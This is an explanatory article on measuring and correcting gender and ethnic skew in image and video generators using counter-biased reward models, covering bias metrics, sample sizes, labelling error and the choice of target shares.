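# Correcting gender skew in image and video generators with counter-biased reward models

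## How a reward model changes who appears in generated images and video

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Many prompts omit details that the image must show. For example, "A person is baking cookies" does not specify a gender, but the clip usually shows someone whom viewers will take for a man or a woman. A generator's default skew is the mix of genders or ethnicities it produces when the prompt does not specify one. In several generators that researchers have examined, this mix contains far more men than women.

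One proposed correction uses a reward model, a second model that scores images for a given prompt. Developers use these scores to tune the generator, and they normally build the reward model to capture what people like in an image. A counter-biased reward model instead gives higher scores to images of whichever group the generator under-represents, so that tuning makes that group appear more often. This might correct the skew, but it might also overshoot. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea and tests it on a video generator.

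### From random noise to a tuned generator

Most generators of this kind are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite processes. The forward process gradually adds noise to a real image until nothing recognisable remains. Developers then train a neural network to reverse this one step at a time, for instance by predicting the noise in a noisy image so that the program can remove some of it. To make a new picture, the generator starts from random noise and repeats the removal step until a clear image emerges, with coarse structure settling before fine detail. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a man on one run and a woman on the next.

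A separate network called a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, which the generator uses at every cleaning step. This encoder is often the text half of CLIP, a model that learned from web images and their captions to measure how well a text fits a picture. Several reward models also start from CLIP.

A diffusion model learns to imitate its training images. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that imitation does not guarantee that users get what they want, and that such models miscount objects, mix up colours and produce blurry pictures. Developers therefore add alignment tuning, which trains the generator further to raise the score a reward model gives its output.

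The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two images for the same prompt, with one labelled as preferred. A ranking of several images can be split into such pairs, so four ranked images yield six. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the best-known collections were made. For Pick-a-Pic, anonymous visitors to a web app typed their own prompts and picked the image they liked better. For ImageReward, annotators scored several images for match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. For HPDv2, the researchers used a language model to clean up real users' prompts, made images with ten different generators and asked annotators to rank them, giving image quality more weight than match with the text.

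The reward model takes an image x and a prompt c and returns a number r(x, c). Training adjusts the model so that r(x⁺, c) > r(x⁻, c) for as many pairs as possible, where x⁺ is the preferred image and x⁻ is the other one. The labels record which image the annotator preferred, but not why. If an annotator picks an image for its warm light and the image also shows a man, the pair counts in favour of both warm light and men. The model can learn to separate the two only from a large and varied set of other pairs.

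During training, the generator produces images for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator's internal settings to make high-scoring images more likely. Lamba and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which treats each noise-removal step as an action and the final score as the reward. They can also use calculus to work backward from the score through the reward model and the generator, then adjust the settings directly, as Cai and colleagues did with video frames. With either method, optimizing too strongly for the score leads to reward hacking, in which the generator exploits quirks of the score and the images get no better or even get worse. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, a training term that grows as the tuned generator moves away from the original.

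In the standard set-up, the reward model scores each image or clip separately, and the training objective has no term for the proportion of men and women across outputs. If clips of men score slightly higher than equally good clips of women, a generator that shows men in 95 of 100 clips earns more reward than one that shows men in 50 and women in 50.

### Putting a number on the mix

Cai and colleagues measure the mix with the proportion bias score for gender, or PBS_G. With N_men for the number of outputs showing men and N_women for the number showing women,

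PBS_G = (N_men − N_women) / (N_men + N_women).

The score, PBS_G, runs from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men). The male share, the fraction of outputs showing men, is easier to picture and equals (1 + PBS_G) / 2.

| PBS_G | Male share | Out of 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 men, no women |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 men, 25 women |
| 0 | 50% | 50 men, 50 women |
| −0.5 | 25% | 25 men, 75 women |
| −1 | 0% | no men, 100 women |

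A change of 0.1 in PBS_G thus means a change of five percentage points in the male share. Both figures use perceived gender, which vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) assign from the frames as one of two categories.

Judging a correction also requires a target share, the gender mix that the tuning is meant to reach. The result is balanced if it matches the target within sampling error, under-corrected if it is still skewed in the original direction, and reversed if it is skewed in the opposite direction. For example, if a generator starts at 90% men and the target is 50%, a result of 54 men in 100 clips after tuning counts as balanced, because chance alone could easily explain the gap. Thirty men would be a reversal. Seventy would be an under-correction, because men would still be a clear majority despite the large shift towards women.

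### One prompt through the pipeline

The cookie prompt comes from the test set of Cai and colleagues and is set in a cosy kitchen with warm light. In their illustration, the base generator VideoCrafter-2 and a tuned version of it, T2V-Turbo-V1, both show a White man. One clip from each model proves little, but the clips raise the question of why both models showed a man.

Some of the gender skew comes from pre-training, the first long stage in which models learn from web data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images that developers have used to train CLIP models. About 42% of the detected people were labelled as men and 35% as women; the other labels were mixed or unclear. The study also compared the share of women in the web images for more than two thousand social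 categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", with the gender lean of models trained on this or similar data. A straight-line fit accounted for 60–70% of the variation, both for CLIP and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Simple counts of who appears with each word therefore predict much of the models' skew but leave a sizeable part unexplained.

The text encoder is one source of this skew. *FAIRT2V* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's encodings of neutral job descriptions with its encodings of the same descriptions plus "male" or "female", and generated 100 videos for each of four jobs. The neutral encodings for CEO and doctor leaned male, and the videos showed mostly men. Those for nurse and teacher leaned female, and the videos showed mostly women. Changing only the encoded prompt reduced the skew substantially, which establishes that the encoder matters. The four-job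 comparison is weaker evidence, and it seems too little to support the paper's claim that the encoder is the primary source of the bias, since an encoder and a generator trained on similar web data would tend to lean the same way whichever one caused the skew.

Cai and colleagues checked WebVid-10M, a training set of video clips, and found that clips of the activities they studied showed slightly more women than men (PBS_G of −0.11, a male share of about 45%). The base video generators still lean heavily male, so Cai and colleagues infer by elimination that the skew probably comes from the image model underlying the video generator. A direct test of the image model would be more convincing.

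Gender can also enter through the preference labels. An annotator comparing two pictures of somebody baking cookies may have to choose between a man and a woman, whatever the instructions ask. Cai and colleagues examined such pairs and found that annotators more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. These tallies are weaker evidence than they look, because if each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time, and one at least as lopsided as 18 to 8 about one time in thirteen.

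*BAFIS* (2026), a dataset of human votes between image generators, provides contrary evidence. One of its generators, FLUX.1-dev, skewed female for English prompts but gained no advantage in the votes from this, and the direction of a generator's gender bias had no significant effect on preference overall. But the comparison is between whole generators, and differences in their image quality can easily hide a small gender preference between two otherwise similar pictures.

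A trait the prompt didn't request can affect a reward model's score even if the annotators have no view about gender. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models trained on human preferences give higher scores to more attractive faces, even with a neutral caption such as "a photo of a face". The test used CLIP as a control, and since many of these reward models start from CLIP, the pattern seems to arise only with the preference training.

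To test reward scores directly, Cai and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, so both men and women were shown baking, for example. Reward models then scored every picture against a prompt that said only "person". The reward gap is the average standardised score for images of men minus that for images of women. (The paper also calls this PBS_G, but the scale differs, and a reward gap can exceed 1.) Plain CLIP had a gap of −0.07, close to even. HPSv2.0, which is CLIP after further training on HPDv2, had a gap of +0.60 in favour of men. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1, trained on an unreleased dataset, had gaps of −0.12 and −0.10, and neither differed significantly from CLIP.

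In an independent study, Abdel Magid and colleagues had several reward models score matched pictures of men and women against job titles. The scores tended to follow US employment statistics, with men scoring higher for majority-male jobs and women for majority-female jobs. But men also scored higher for a fair number of majority-female jobs, while women did not score higher for any majority-male job.

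Tuning can turn a reward model's gap in scores into a gap in who appears. Cai and colleagues tuned one video generator separately against each of the three preference-trained reward models, then measured the gender mix in clips from prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. Tuning against HPSv2.0 raised the male share from about 90% to about 96%, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore lowered it to about 61% and 69%. The direction of each change matches the sign of the reward gap, but the sizes match much less well. HPSv2.1 and PickScore produced by far the largest changes, though their gaps are barely distinguishable from CLIP's. T2V-Turbo-V1, however, whose developers tuned it against HPSv2.1 and two other models, shows more men than the generator it came from, possibly because of those additions. A reward gap measured on still pictures is therefore a rough guide to what tuning will do.

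Abdel Magid and colleagues found a related effect in still images without retraining any generator. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then altered the noise step by step to raise a reward model's score. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the images that initially showed women ended up labeled "male"; with CLIP, 26% did. A CLIP-based classifier assigned the labels, so the CLIP result in particular should be treated with some caution.

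### The idea of a deliberate counterweight

Cai and colleagues proposed to reduce the male skew deliberately, after HPSv2.1 and PickScore had done so by accident. They trained a woman-preferring reward model, RM_W, on pairs of images showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, with the woman always labelled as preferred. For comparison, they flipped the labels to train a man-preferring model, RM_M. They chose not to train a neutral reward model, which would give equal scores to images differing only in the person's gender or ethnicity. They argued that because the generator starts out so skewed towards men, equal scores would preserve or reinforce the imbalance, whereas scores favouring women could pull the output back towards the middle. Tuning the generator against RM_W lowered the male share considerably.

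Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study of text generation, *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which measured how favourably GPT-2, an early language model, portrayed people from different groups. Nanyun Peng co-wrote both papers. Sheng and colleagues used an automatic search to find short strings of near-nonsense words, called triggers, that shifted the portrayals when placed in front of a prompt. They used no reward model and left GPT-2 itself unchanged. Some triggers strengthened the existing bias between two groups, some reversed it, and others narrowed the gap. The amount of control varied a lot from one pair of groups to another. Sheng and colleagues suggested that smooth adjustment may be difficult because GPT-2's vocabulary consists of discrete units (words and pieces of words), so a trigger can change only in jumps. A reward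 model allows finer adjustment, at least in principle, because developers can vary both the mix of preference pairs and the weight of the score.

Direct evidence for counter-biased reward models is still limited. It comes mainly from a study by Cai and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, whose tuning experiments used only one video generator, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2 called VCM-VC2. Work by Abdel Magid and colleagues supports the link between reward scores and who appears, but they examined existing reward models and did not test counter-biased ones.

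## Measuring the default skew before changing anything

A counter-biased reward model pushes a generator in one direction, so developers first need to measure the direction and size of the generator's existing skew. Extra reward for women can help if nine in ten of the people a generator shows are men, but it would worsen the skew in a generator that already shows mostly women, as at least one large commercial product does. Developers also need to check the reward models they already use for picture quality, since these can add their own skew during tuning.

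### From an open prompt to a male share

Cai and colleagues call their audit VideoBiasEval. Every prompt follows the pattern "A/An [actor] is [verb]-ing [context]", with no gender given. The actor is a "person", usually with an ethnicity in front. Each of the 42 verbs, which include bake, fish, lift, pray and sweep, has one fixed context, such as a cosy kitchen for baking. Combining the verbs with seven ethnic labels (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) gives 294 prompts. Each generator makes ten videos per prompt from different random starting noise, so it produces 2,940 videos in total.

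Cai and colleagues chose verbs that earlier studies had linked to a particular gender or ethnic group and that describe actions easy to recognise in a short clip. Because the verbs are not a random sample of human activity, another list could give a higher or lower average.

The ethnic labels are needed because the generators show mostly White people when given only "a person", so a gender count from those clips would mostly describe White people. About 97% of the people in videos from the generator ModelScope are White, and about 89% of those from VideoCrafter-2, if each group's score is its share of the videos minus one fifth, the share it would have in an even mix of the five groups that appeared at all. The paper instead defines the score as the share minus one seventh, which would put ModelScope at about 91%. But several groups score below minus one seventh, so that definition would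 give them negative shares, which is impossible.

To label a video, the program takes 16 evenly spaced frames. Three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B) each label the person in every frame as a man or a woman and pick one of the seven ethnicities. Each model's most frequent label across the frames becomes its vote, and the majority vote becomes the video's label. Cai and colleagues used three models because single models had proved unstable in early trials and sometimes reported attributes the video did not show.

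The scheme has no label for a person whose gender is unclear, which can matter a great deal in other settings. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that in animal stories by six language models, 57% of characters had a neutral gender or none, 41% were male and 2% were female.

Three researchers checked 400 of the videos by eye. The models' labels correlated with the human ones at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. Cai and colleagues also report kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. The correction is important here because about 92% of the people in the checked videos were men, so a judge who always answered "man" would be right 92% of the time but get a kappa of 0. A perfect judge would get 1. The kappa for gender was 0.91, but the paper presents it as agreement among the human annotators, so the correlation is better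 evidence about the models. The annotators' task was also fairly easy, since they only had to verify whether a video showed a given attribute.

### What the untuned generators show

Cai and colleagues tested three video generators that had not been preference-tuned. They later tuned one of them, VCM-VC2, the faster version of VideoCrafter-2.

| Generator | PBS_G | Male share | Lowest ethnic group | Highest ethnic group |
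|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.48 | 74% | Black, 70% | Latino, 82% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.76 | 88% | Black, 81% | Latino, 93% |
| VCM-VC2 | 0.80 | 90% | East Asian, 86% | Latino, 93% |

Men are a clear majority in every group and every generator. The Latino prompts produce the highest share of men each time, and the wording may be part of the reason, because "Latino" is a masculine form. *Beyond Content* (2025) provides some support for this. It compared English prompts with prompts in languages with grammatical gender. For one set of grammatically feminine French words, the image generator FLUX showed men in 93% of images when prompted in English, but in only 53% when prompted with the French word. If grammatical gender can change the results this much, "Latino person" is probably not a neutral prompt.

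The WebVid-10M training clips do not explain this male majority, because they lean slightly towards women (PBS_G of −0.11). The clips may well explain the direction of the ethnicity skew, since they over-represent white people and the generators' output does so even more.

### How many videos are enough

Ten videos per prompt is a small sample. If a generator's true male share is p and it makes n independent videos, the measured share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. PBS_G equals 2p − 1, so its margin is twice as wide, or about 1.96/√n when p is near 0.5.

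| Videos | Margin on PBS_G | Margin on male share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.62 | ±31 points |
| 70 | ±0.23 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±0.10 | ±5 points |
| 2,940 | ±0.04 | ±2 points |

The top row applies to a single prompt, such as an Indian person sweeping. A perfectly balanced generator would still produce seven or more people of the same gender in ten videos about a third of the time. Across 294 prompts, roughly a hundred would have a PBS_G of at least 0.4 in one direction or the other by chance, and a chart of these scores would look full of stereotypes. A small sample can also exaggerate a real skew. A generator whose true share is 90% men will show ten men in ten videos about one time in three, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that it never shows women.

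Pooling the seven ethnic groups gives 70 videos per verb. That is enough to show that a verb with 90% men in its videos leans male, but too few to call a verb balanced, since a true share of 60% could produce a measured 50%. Estimating the male share to within 5 points with 95% confidence requires 1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.05, which gives n = 384.2, or 385 videos per verb. The 42 verbs would then need 16,170 videos, more than five times what Cai and colleagues made for each generator.

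The overall averages are much more precise. With 2,940 videos, the margin of error is at most 0.04, so the gap between ModelScope at 0.48 and VideoCrafter-2 at 0.76 is far too large to be chance. But this margin covers only random variation in the starting noise, not how the averages might change with verbs other than these 42, different contexts or a word other than "person".

### Errors that more videos do not remove

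Labelling errors stay the same size however many videos an auditor makes. Suppose the models mistake a fraction a of men for women and a fraction b of women for men. The measured male share is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If 2% of men and 2% of women are mislabelled, a generator that produces 90% men will measure as 88.4% men. Equal error rates always pull the result towards 50%, so they make a strong skew look slightly milder than it is. Near parity, equal rates cancel out, but unequal rates distort the result. If 2% of men and 8% of women are mislabelled, a perfectly balanced generator will measure as 53% men, even in a sample of a million videos.

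Cai and colleagues tested for this by recalculating PBS_G on only the checked videos where the models agreed with the human majority on gender, which was 99.0% of them. The score rose from 0.846 to 0.863, a difference well within chance, which is reassuring for the baseline. However, a score of 0.846 means that only about 31 of the 400 videos show women, so the four or so disputed videos could be a sizeable share of those. The rise is close to what would happen if the models had labelled all four as women and the annotators had disagreed. In that case, about one "woman" label in eight would be wrong, though this is only an inference from rounded figures.

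So the human check is good evidence that the untuned generators show mostly men, but it gives rather weak support for trusting the labels on women. Tuning towards women will produce many more women to label, possibly drawn in a different style. Before calling the result balanced, an auditor should repeat the human check on the tuned generator's output, with plenty of women in the sample.

### Skews in other generators

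Several teams have counted men and women in still images, which are cheaper to make than video. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, on 20 occupations. Each model generated 20 images for each of five phrasings per occupation, for 8,000 images in total. Men appeared in 76.4% of them. In half of the occupations, such as librarian and hair stylist, most US workers are women, but men still appeared in 57.6% of those images.

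The skew did not shrink steadily in newer versions. The male share was about 77% for the two oldest, rose to 81% for SDXL and fell to 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown had 100 images for each combination of occupation and generator, which gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so they rightly flagged 16 of the 80 combinations as too close to 50% to call. They labeled gender with DeepFace, a face-analysis program. One author checked 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels, but because the sample was small, the program's true accuracy could be between about 86% and 99%.

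In commercial products, the direction of the skew depends on the company. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in late January 2026. Each of the four prompts used a different wording for a human being, included the word "photorealistic", and named no activity. Each generator made 400 images per prompt, and DeepFace again supplied the labels. Across the four prompts, GPT Image 1.5 showed 70.6% men, a PBS_G of about 0.41. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed 93.7% women, a PBS_G of about −0.87, so its skew is larger than VideoCrafter-2's and in the opposite direction. More than 95% of the people from each generator were White.

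| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images per cell, the margin of error is at most 5 points, far too small to explain the differences between wordings. An audit of GPT Image 1.5 would suggest adding women if the prompt was "a human being" and adding men if it was "someone". Balestri treated both products as black boxes, so he could not determine whether the training images, later tuning or hidden rewriting of prompts produced these defaults.

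This is a problem for any correction that starts from a single number. Cai and colleagues used "person" throughout, so their baseline holds only for that word, and nobody knows how VideoCrafter-2 would respond to "someone". A developer planning to tune a generator should measure several wordings first. If some skew towards men and others towards women, as with GPT Image 1.5, a single push towards women will reduce the skew for some prompts and increase it for others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a counter-biased reward model would have to favour men.

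Smaller or older audits mostly fit the picture of strong skews that vary by product and occupation:

- Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with OpenAI's earlier GPT-image-1, covering five occupations. Men appeared in 68.5%, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same five. At 20 images per occupation, the figures for single jobs have margins of about 20 points.
- *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested DALL-E 3, Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade. More than 110 of its 120 cases differed significantly from an even split, where luck would produce about six. Three of the four generators showed mostly men as CEOs, pilots and scientists.

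Audits of commercial video generators are less thorough. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that every secretary in the videos it examined from OpenAI's Sora was a woman. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) measured how closely videos of 17 occupations and 7 awards resembled videos of different social groups. The associations mirrored the real make-up of those jobs and awards, but they can't be converted into a male share. *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for video with sound, informally observes that Google's Veo 3 mostly shows White people and that Seedance, a generator from an Asian developer, mostly shows Asian people. These findings don't show that commercial video generators in general favour men, so a developer would have to measure the male share for the product in question.

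### Auditing the reward models

The remaining step before any tuning is to inspect the reward models and the human choices they were trained on. To examine the human choices in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, Cai and colleagues used a language model to extract gender, ethnicity and activity from the captions, and their three vision-language models to label the pictures. They kept comparisons that involved one of the 42 verbs, 28,783 from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. To measure gender preference, they then used only the pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other.

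This produced the tallies reported earlier, with men ahead for most verbs in HPDv2 and women ahead for most in Pick-a-Pic. Each verb counts once, however many pairs it had and whether the winner took 51% or 90% of the choices. The tallies therefore give some indication of the skew's direction but almost none of its size. The share of all man-against-woman pairs that the man won would be a better statistic and easy to compute from the same data.

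The paper's ethnicity figures have a different weakness. White people account for 43% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, which Cai and colleagues interpret as a strong preference for White people. But annotators can only choose from the pictures they are shown. If 43% of those pictures showed White people, annotators who ignored ethnicity would produce the same figure.

The reward gap is a more direct test, since every reward model scores the same pictures. FLUX generated the pictures, and three people checked whether a sample of 100 showed the intended gender and ethnicity. All three agreed that 77 did, and at least two agreed that 97 did. The scores are standardised, so a gap of +0.60 means that the average picture of a man scores 0.6 standard deviations higher than the average picture of a woman. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen picture of a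 man will outscore a randomly chosen picture of a woman about two-thirds of the time. With a gap of −0.10, this falls to about 47% of the time.

| Reward model | Average gap | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | East Asian, −0.13 | White, +0.03 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | East Asian, +0.48 | Black, +0.73 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | East Asian, −0.30 | Black, +0.03 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | Latino, −0.35 | Indian, +0.15 |

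HPSv2.0 favours men in every ethnic group. The average skews of HPSv2.1 and PickScore are small because gender gaps in different ethnic groups partly cancel out. PickScore favours Latina women over Latino men by a third of a standard deviation, and Indian men over Indian women by about half as much. Both gaps differ from CLIP's by more than chance would explain, although PickScore's average does not. Tuning against PickScore cut the male share substantially, even though a developer who saw only its average might reasonably take it for a neutral reward model.

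Gender may not explain all of the gaps. FLUX may draw men and women in different clothes, light or poses, and a reward model that favors certain lighting would then show a gender gap without responding to gender itself. CLIP's near-zero gap on the same pictures rules out the simplest alternative, that the pictures of men match the prompts better, but it can't rule out a difference in style that only a preference-trained model rewards. The distinction matters a lot for fixing the reward model but hardly matters for tuning, because the generator will get higher rewards for showing men in either case.

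### Who appears when a score goes up

Abdel Magid and colleagues examined how reward models affect race and sexualisation as well as gender. They tested race with the noise-altering experiment described earlier, which covered 15 jobs, four races and two genders. They used FLUX to generate three reference pictures of each combination, such as a Black female doctor, to guide the search for starting noise. They labelled the people in the pictures before and after altering the noise by comparing each picture with photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender.

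Of the people who did not start out White, 89.2% ended up White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who started out White nearly always stayed White.

The reward models must be responsible for much of the change, because the results differed when Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the process and changed the noise to lower the score. People who were not White then tended to remain so, and with HPS and ImageReward more people of other races turned Black. These generators show mostly White people by default, and noise that yields a Black female doctor may be rare, so almost any disturbance could return the picture to the default, but that would have happened in both runs. The exact percentages are less certain, because the labels allow only four races and Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that the search did not always find the intended person.

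They also scored matched, realistic pictures of people without altering anything. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". This contrasts with Cai and colleagues' result for HPSv2.0, which scored White people slightly below the other groups. The two teams used different pictures and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS. A reward model's ethnic bias on one set of pictures apparently doesn't reliably predict its bias on another.

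Job titles produced the largest gender differences. For each reward model, Abdel Magid and colleagues listed the 30 descriptions with the biggest gap between men and women, and on average 27 of the 30 were occupations. Scores for occupations tend to follow US employment statistics. The effect was strongest for plain portraits of faces and weaker for pictures with uniforms and workplaces. Perhaps gender affects the score most when the picture contains little else that could match the job. If so, an audit with bare portraits will overstate the gap in detailed scenes like the cosy kitchen.

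The sexualisation test used prompts that stated a gender, such as a full-body photo of a woman riding a bike. It used an image classifier to detect sexual content before and after the noise adjustment. PickScore had the worst result, raising the share of pictures with sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. With one of the three generators tested, PickScore raised the share of pictures with sexual content by 25 points.

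PickScore also has an average gender gap close to zero, and tuning a generator to score higher on it makes women appear more often, so it would look like a good choice for correcting a male skew if we only counted heads. PBS_G doesn't measure how women are portrayed, because it counts a woman in a bikini the same as a woman in a lab coat.

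## Choosing the share of women and men to aim for

Developers need a target share before they build a counter-biased reward model, because the target determines which gender the reward should favour and when to stop tuning. An audit can show that men appear in 90% of a generator's clips, but not what the figure should be. The main candidates are equal shares, the real share in the activity or occupation, the share in the population of a country or the world, a share that each user sets, and the generator's existing share. For many prompts the choice makes little difference, but for some, two reasonable targets require corrections in opposite directions.

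### The candidates

Half men and half women is the simplest target. A prompt such as "a person is sitting" gives no reason to expect a man, and a developer needs no outside data to aim for 50%. An equal split also avoids carrying past discrimination into new pictures. The main objection is that it can misrepresent the real world. Women make up 3.1% of carpenters in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an equal split would show them at about 16 times their real share. That might suit a careers poster, but it would mislead readers of an article about who works on building sites.

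Cai and colleagues use equal shares of women and men both as a reference point for measurement and as a target, and the two uses don't fit together well. They call a PBS_G of zero a "diagnostic benchmark" and deny that it describes the real world or that identical proportions are always appropriate. But they also count shifts towards a more balanced gender ratio as improvement, present the woman-preferring reward model as a way to reach "gender equilibrium", and suggest searching for the mix of preference pairs that minimises overall bias. Aiming for zero is defensible for much of their test set, since many of the 42 verbs, such as cough, laugh, sleep and stand, describe things that everybody does, and the real share is presumably close to half. The real share may be further from half for fishing or baking, so aiming for zero there needs a separate argument.

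Matching the real share in each activity or occupation would make the output accurate, and a developer could defend the choice by citing official statistics. It would also preserve whatever unfairness lies behind those statistics. Someone must also decide which statistic applies. Women are 26% of US chefs and head cooks, 44% of cooks and 57% of food preparation workers, so for "a person is cooking" the choice of category determines whether the target has a male or a female majority. The cookie prompt describes a cosy kitchen rather than a bakery, and the share of women among paid bakers (62.5%) may differ from the share among people who bake at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, including actors and economists.

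The real share and an equal split are sometimes nearly the same. For the prompt "a scientist", *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* reports 0% women from Stable Cascade, 4% from SDXL, 32% from Emu and 76% from DALL-E 3. It also raises the question of whether such tools should aim for real-world statistics or a 50:50 split. The choice makes almost no difference for this prompt, because women hold 49.4% of US jobs in life, physical and social science, a broad category that includes technicians. Under either target, Stable Cascade, SDXL and Emu would need to show more women, and DALL-E 3 would need to show more men.

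A developer could instead use the shares of women and men in a whole population as the target for every activity. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces from eight generators with estimates for the world's population, which is close to half women and half men. Only two, Kolors and Wan2.1, came reasonably close on gender. This target is hard to tell apart from an equal split. Women made up 47.4% of employed people in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, and an auditor would need about 1,400 videos to get a margin of error as small as the 2.6-point gap between that share and 50%.

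The choice of population matters far more for ethnicity than for gender. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* estimates that White people make up about 11% of the world's population, but they make up 73% of employed people in the United States. Location probably matters for gender too when a prompt names a job, since a job's gender mix can vary by country. The developer would then have to ask or guess where the user is. Meta's Emu may already adapt to location in some respects. When researchers used a Pakistani phone number to ask it for a politician, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag.

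The developer could also leave the default alone to avoid imposing a view, and let users type "woman" or "man". But developers have already shaped these defaults, if only by accident, through their choice of training images and reward models. The results also vary too much to be a neutral record of anything. For "a scientist", they range from no women to three-quarters women, and a small change of wording can reverse the skew of GPT Image 1.5.

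### Carpenters and nurses

Equal shares and real shares conflict most clearly in jobs that one gender dominates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 3.1% of US carpenters and 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025. These averages omit October, when a government shutdown prevented data collection, but that can hardly affect gaps this large. Suppose that a generator shows 90% men for "a carpenter" and 30% men for "a registered nurse".

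| Target | Carpenters: male share | Correction | Nurses: male share | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points fewer men | 50% | 20 points more men |
| Share of all US workers | 53% | 37 points fewer men | 53% | 23 points more men |
| US share in the occupation | 97% | 7 points more men | 13% | 17 points fewer men |
| Existing default | 90% | none | 30% | none |

A developer who wants equal shares of women and men should reward depictions of women as carpenters and men as nurses. The reverse applies if the goal is to match the actual shares in each occupation. Under either target, a reward model that favours women everywhere, such as RM_W, would push one of these occupations in the right direction and the other in the wrong one.

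The two targets conflict whenever the model's default share lies between 50% and the real share. There is then a case for leaving the prompt alone, because any step towards one target is a step away from the other. When the default lies outside that range, the developer would push in the same direction for either target. For example, in the jobs where most US workers are women, Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion models still showed more men than women. Adding women there would help under either target, though a developer aiming for equal shares would stop much sooner.

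### One prompt, one group or the whole output

A target share can also apply either to each prompt or to all prompts together. Suppose a generator shows only women baking and only men fishing. If it makes equal numbers of baking and fishing clips, its overall PBS_G is zero, even though every clip follows a stereotype. An equal split within every prompt rules this out and also guarantees an equal split overall.

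Even if a generator meets its occupational target for every prompt, the overall share of women and men it shows depends on what users request, which the developer doesn't control. A generator that matches the real shares for carpenters and nurses will show 55% men if users ask for the two jobs equally often. If users ask for them in proportion to the number of Americans who do each job (about 1.2 million carpenters and 3.5 million nurses), it will show 34% men.

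An average can also hide differences between ethnic groups. When Cai and colleagues tuned their generator against PickScore, the average male share fell to 69%. It fell from 86% to 57% for prompts about an East Asian person, but only from 93% to 86% for prompts about a Latino person. A developer looking at the average would miss that Latina women remained rare. A generator can also be balanced on one attribute and skewed on another. Kolors is roughly even on gender, but over 80% of the faces it produces are White.

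A population target might differ by racial group. In the United States, women are 51% of Black workers and 47% of White workers, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for the third quarter of 2026. The annual table lists the share of women and the share of Black workers in each occupation, but not the share of women among Black nurses, so a developer would need other data to set a target for "a Black nurse".

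Finer targets also take more videos to check. Estimating the share of women and men to within 5 percentage points takes 385 videos, so checking each of the 294 combinations of verb and ethnicity in Cai and colleagues' test set would take 113,190.

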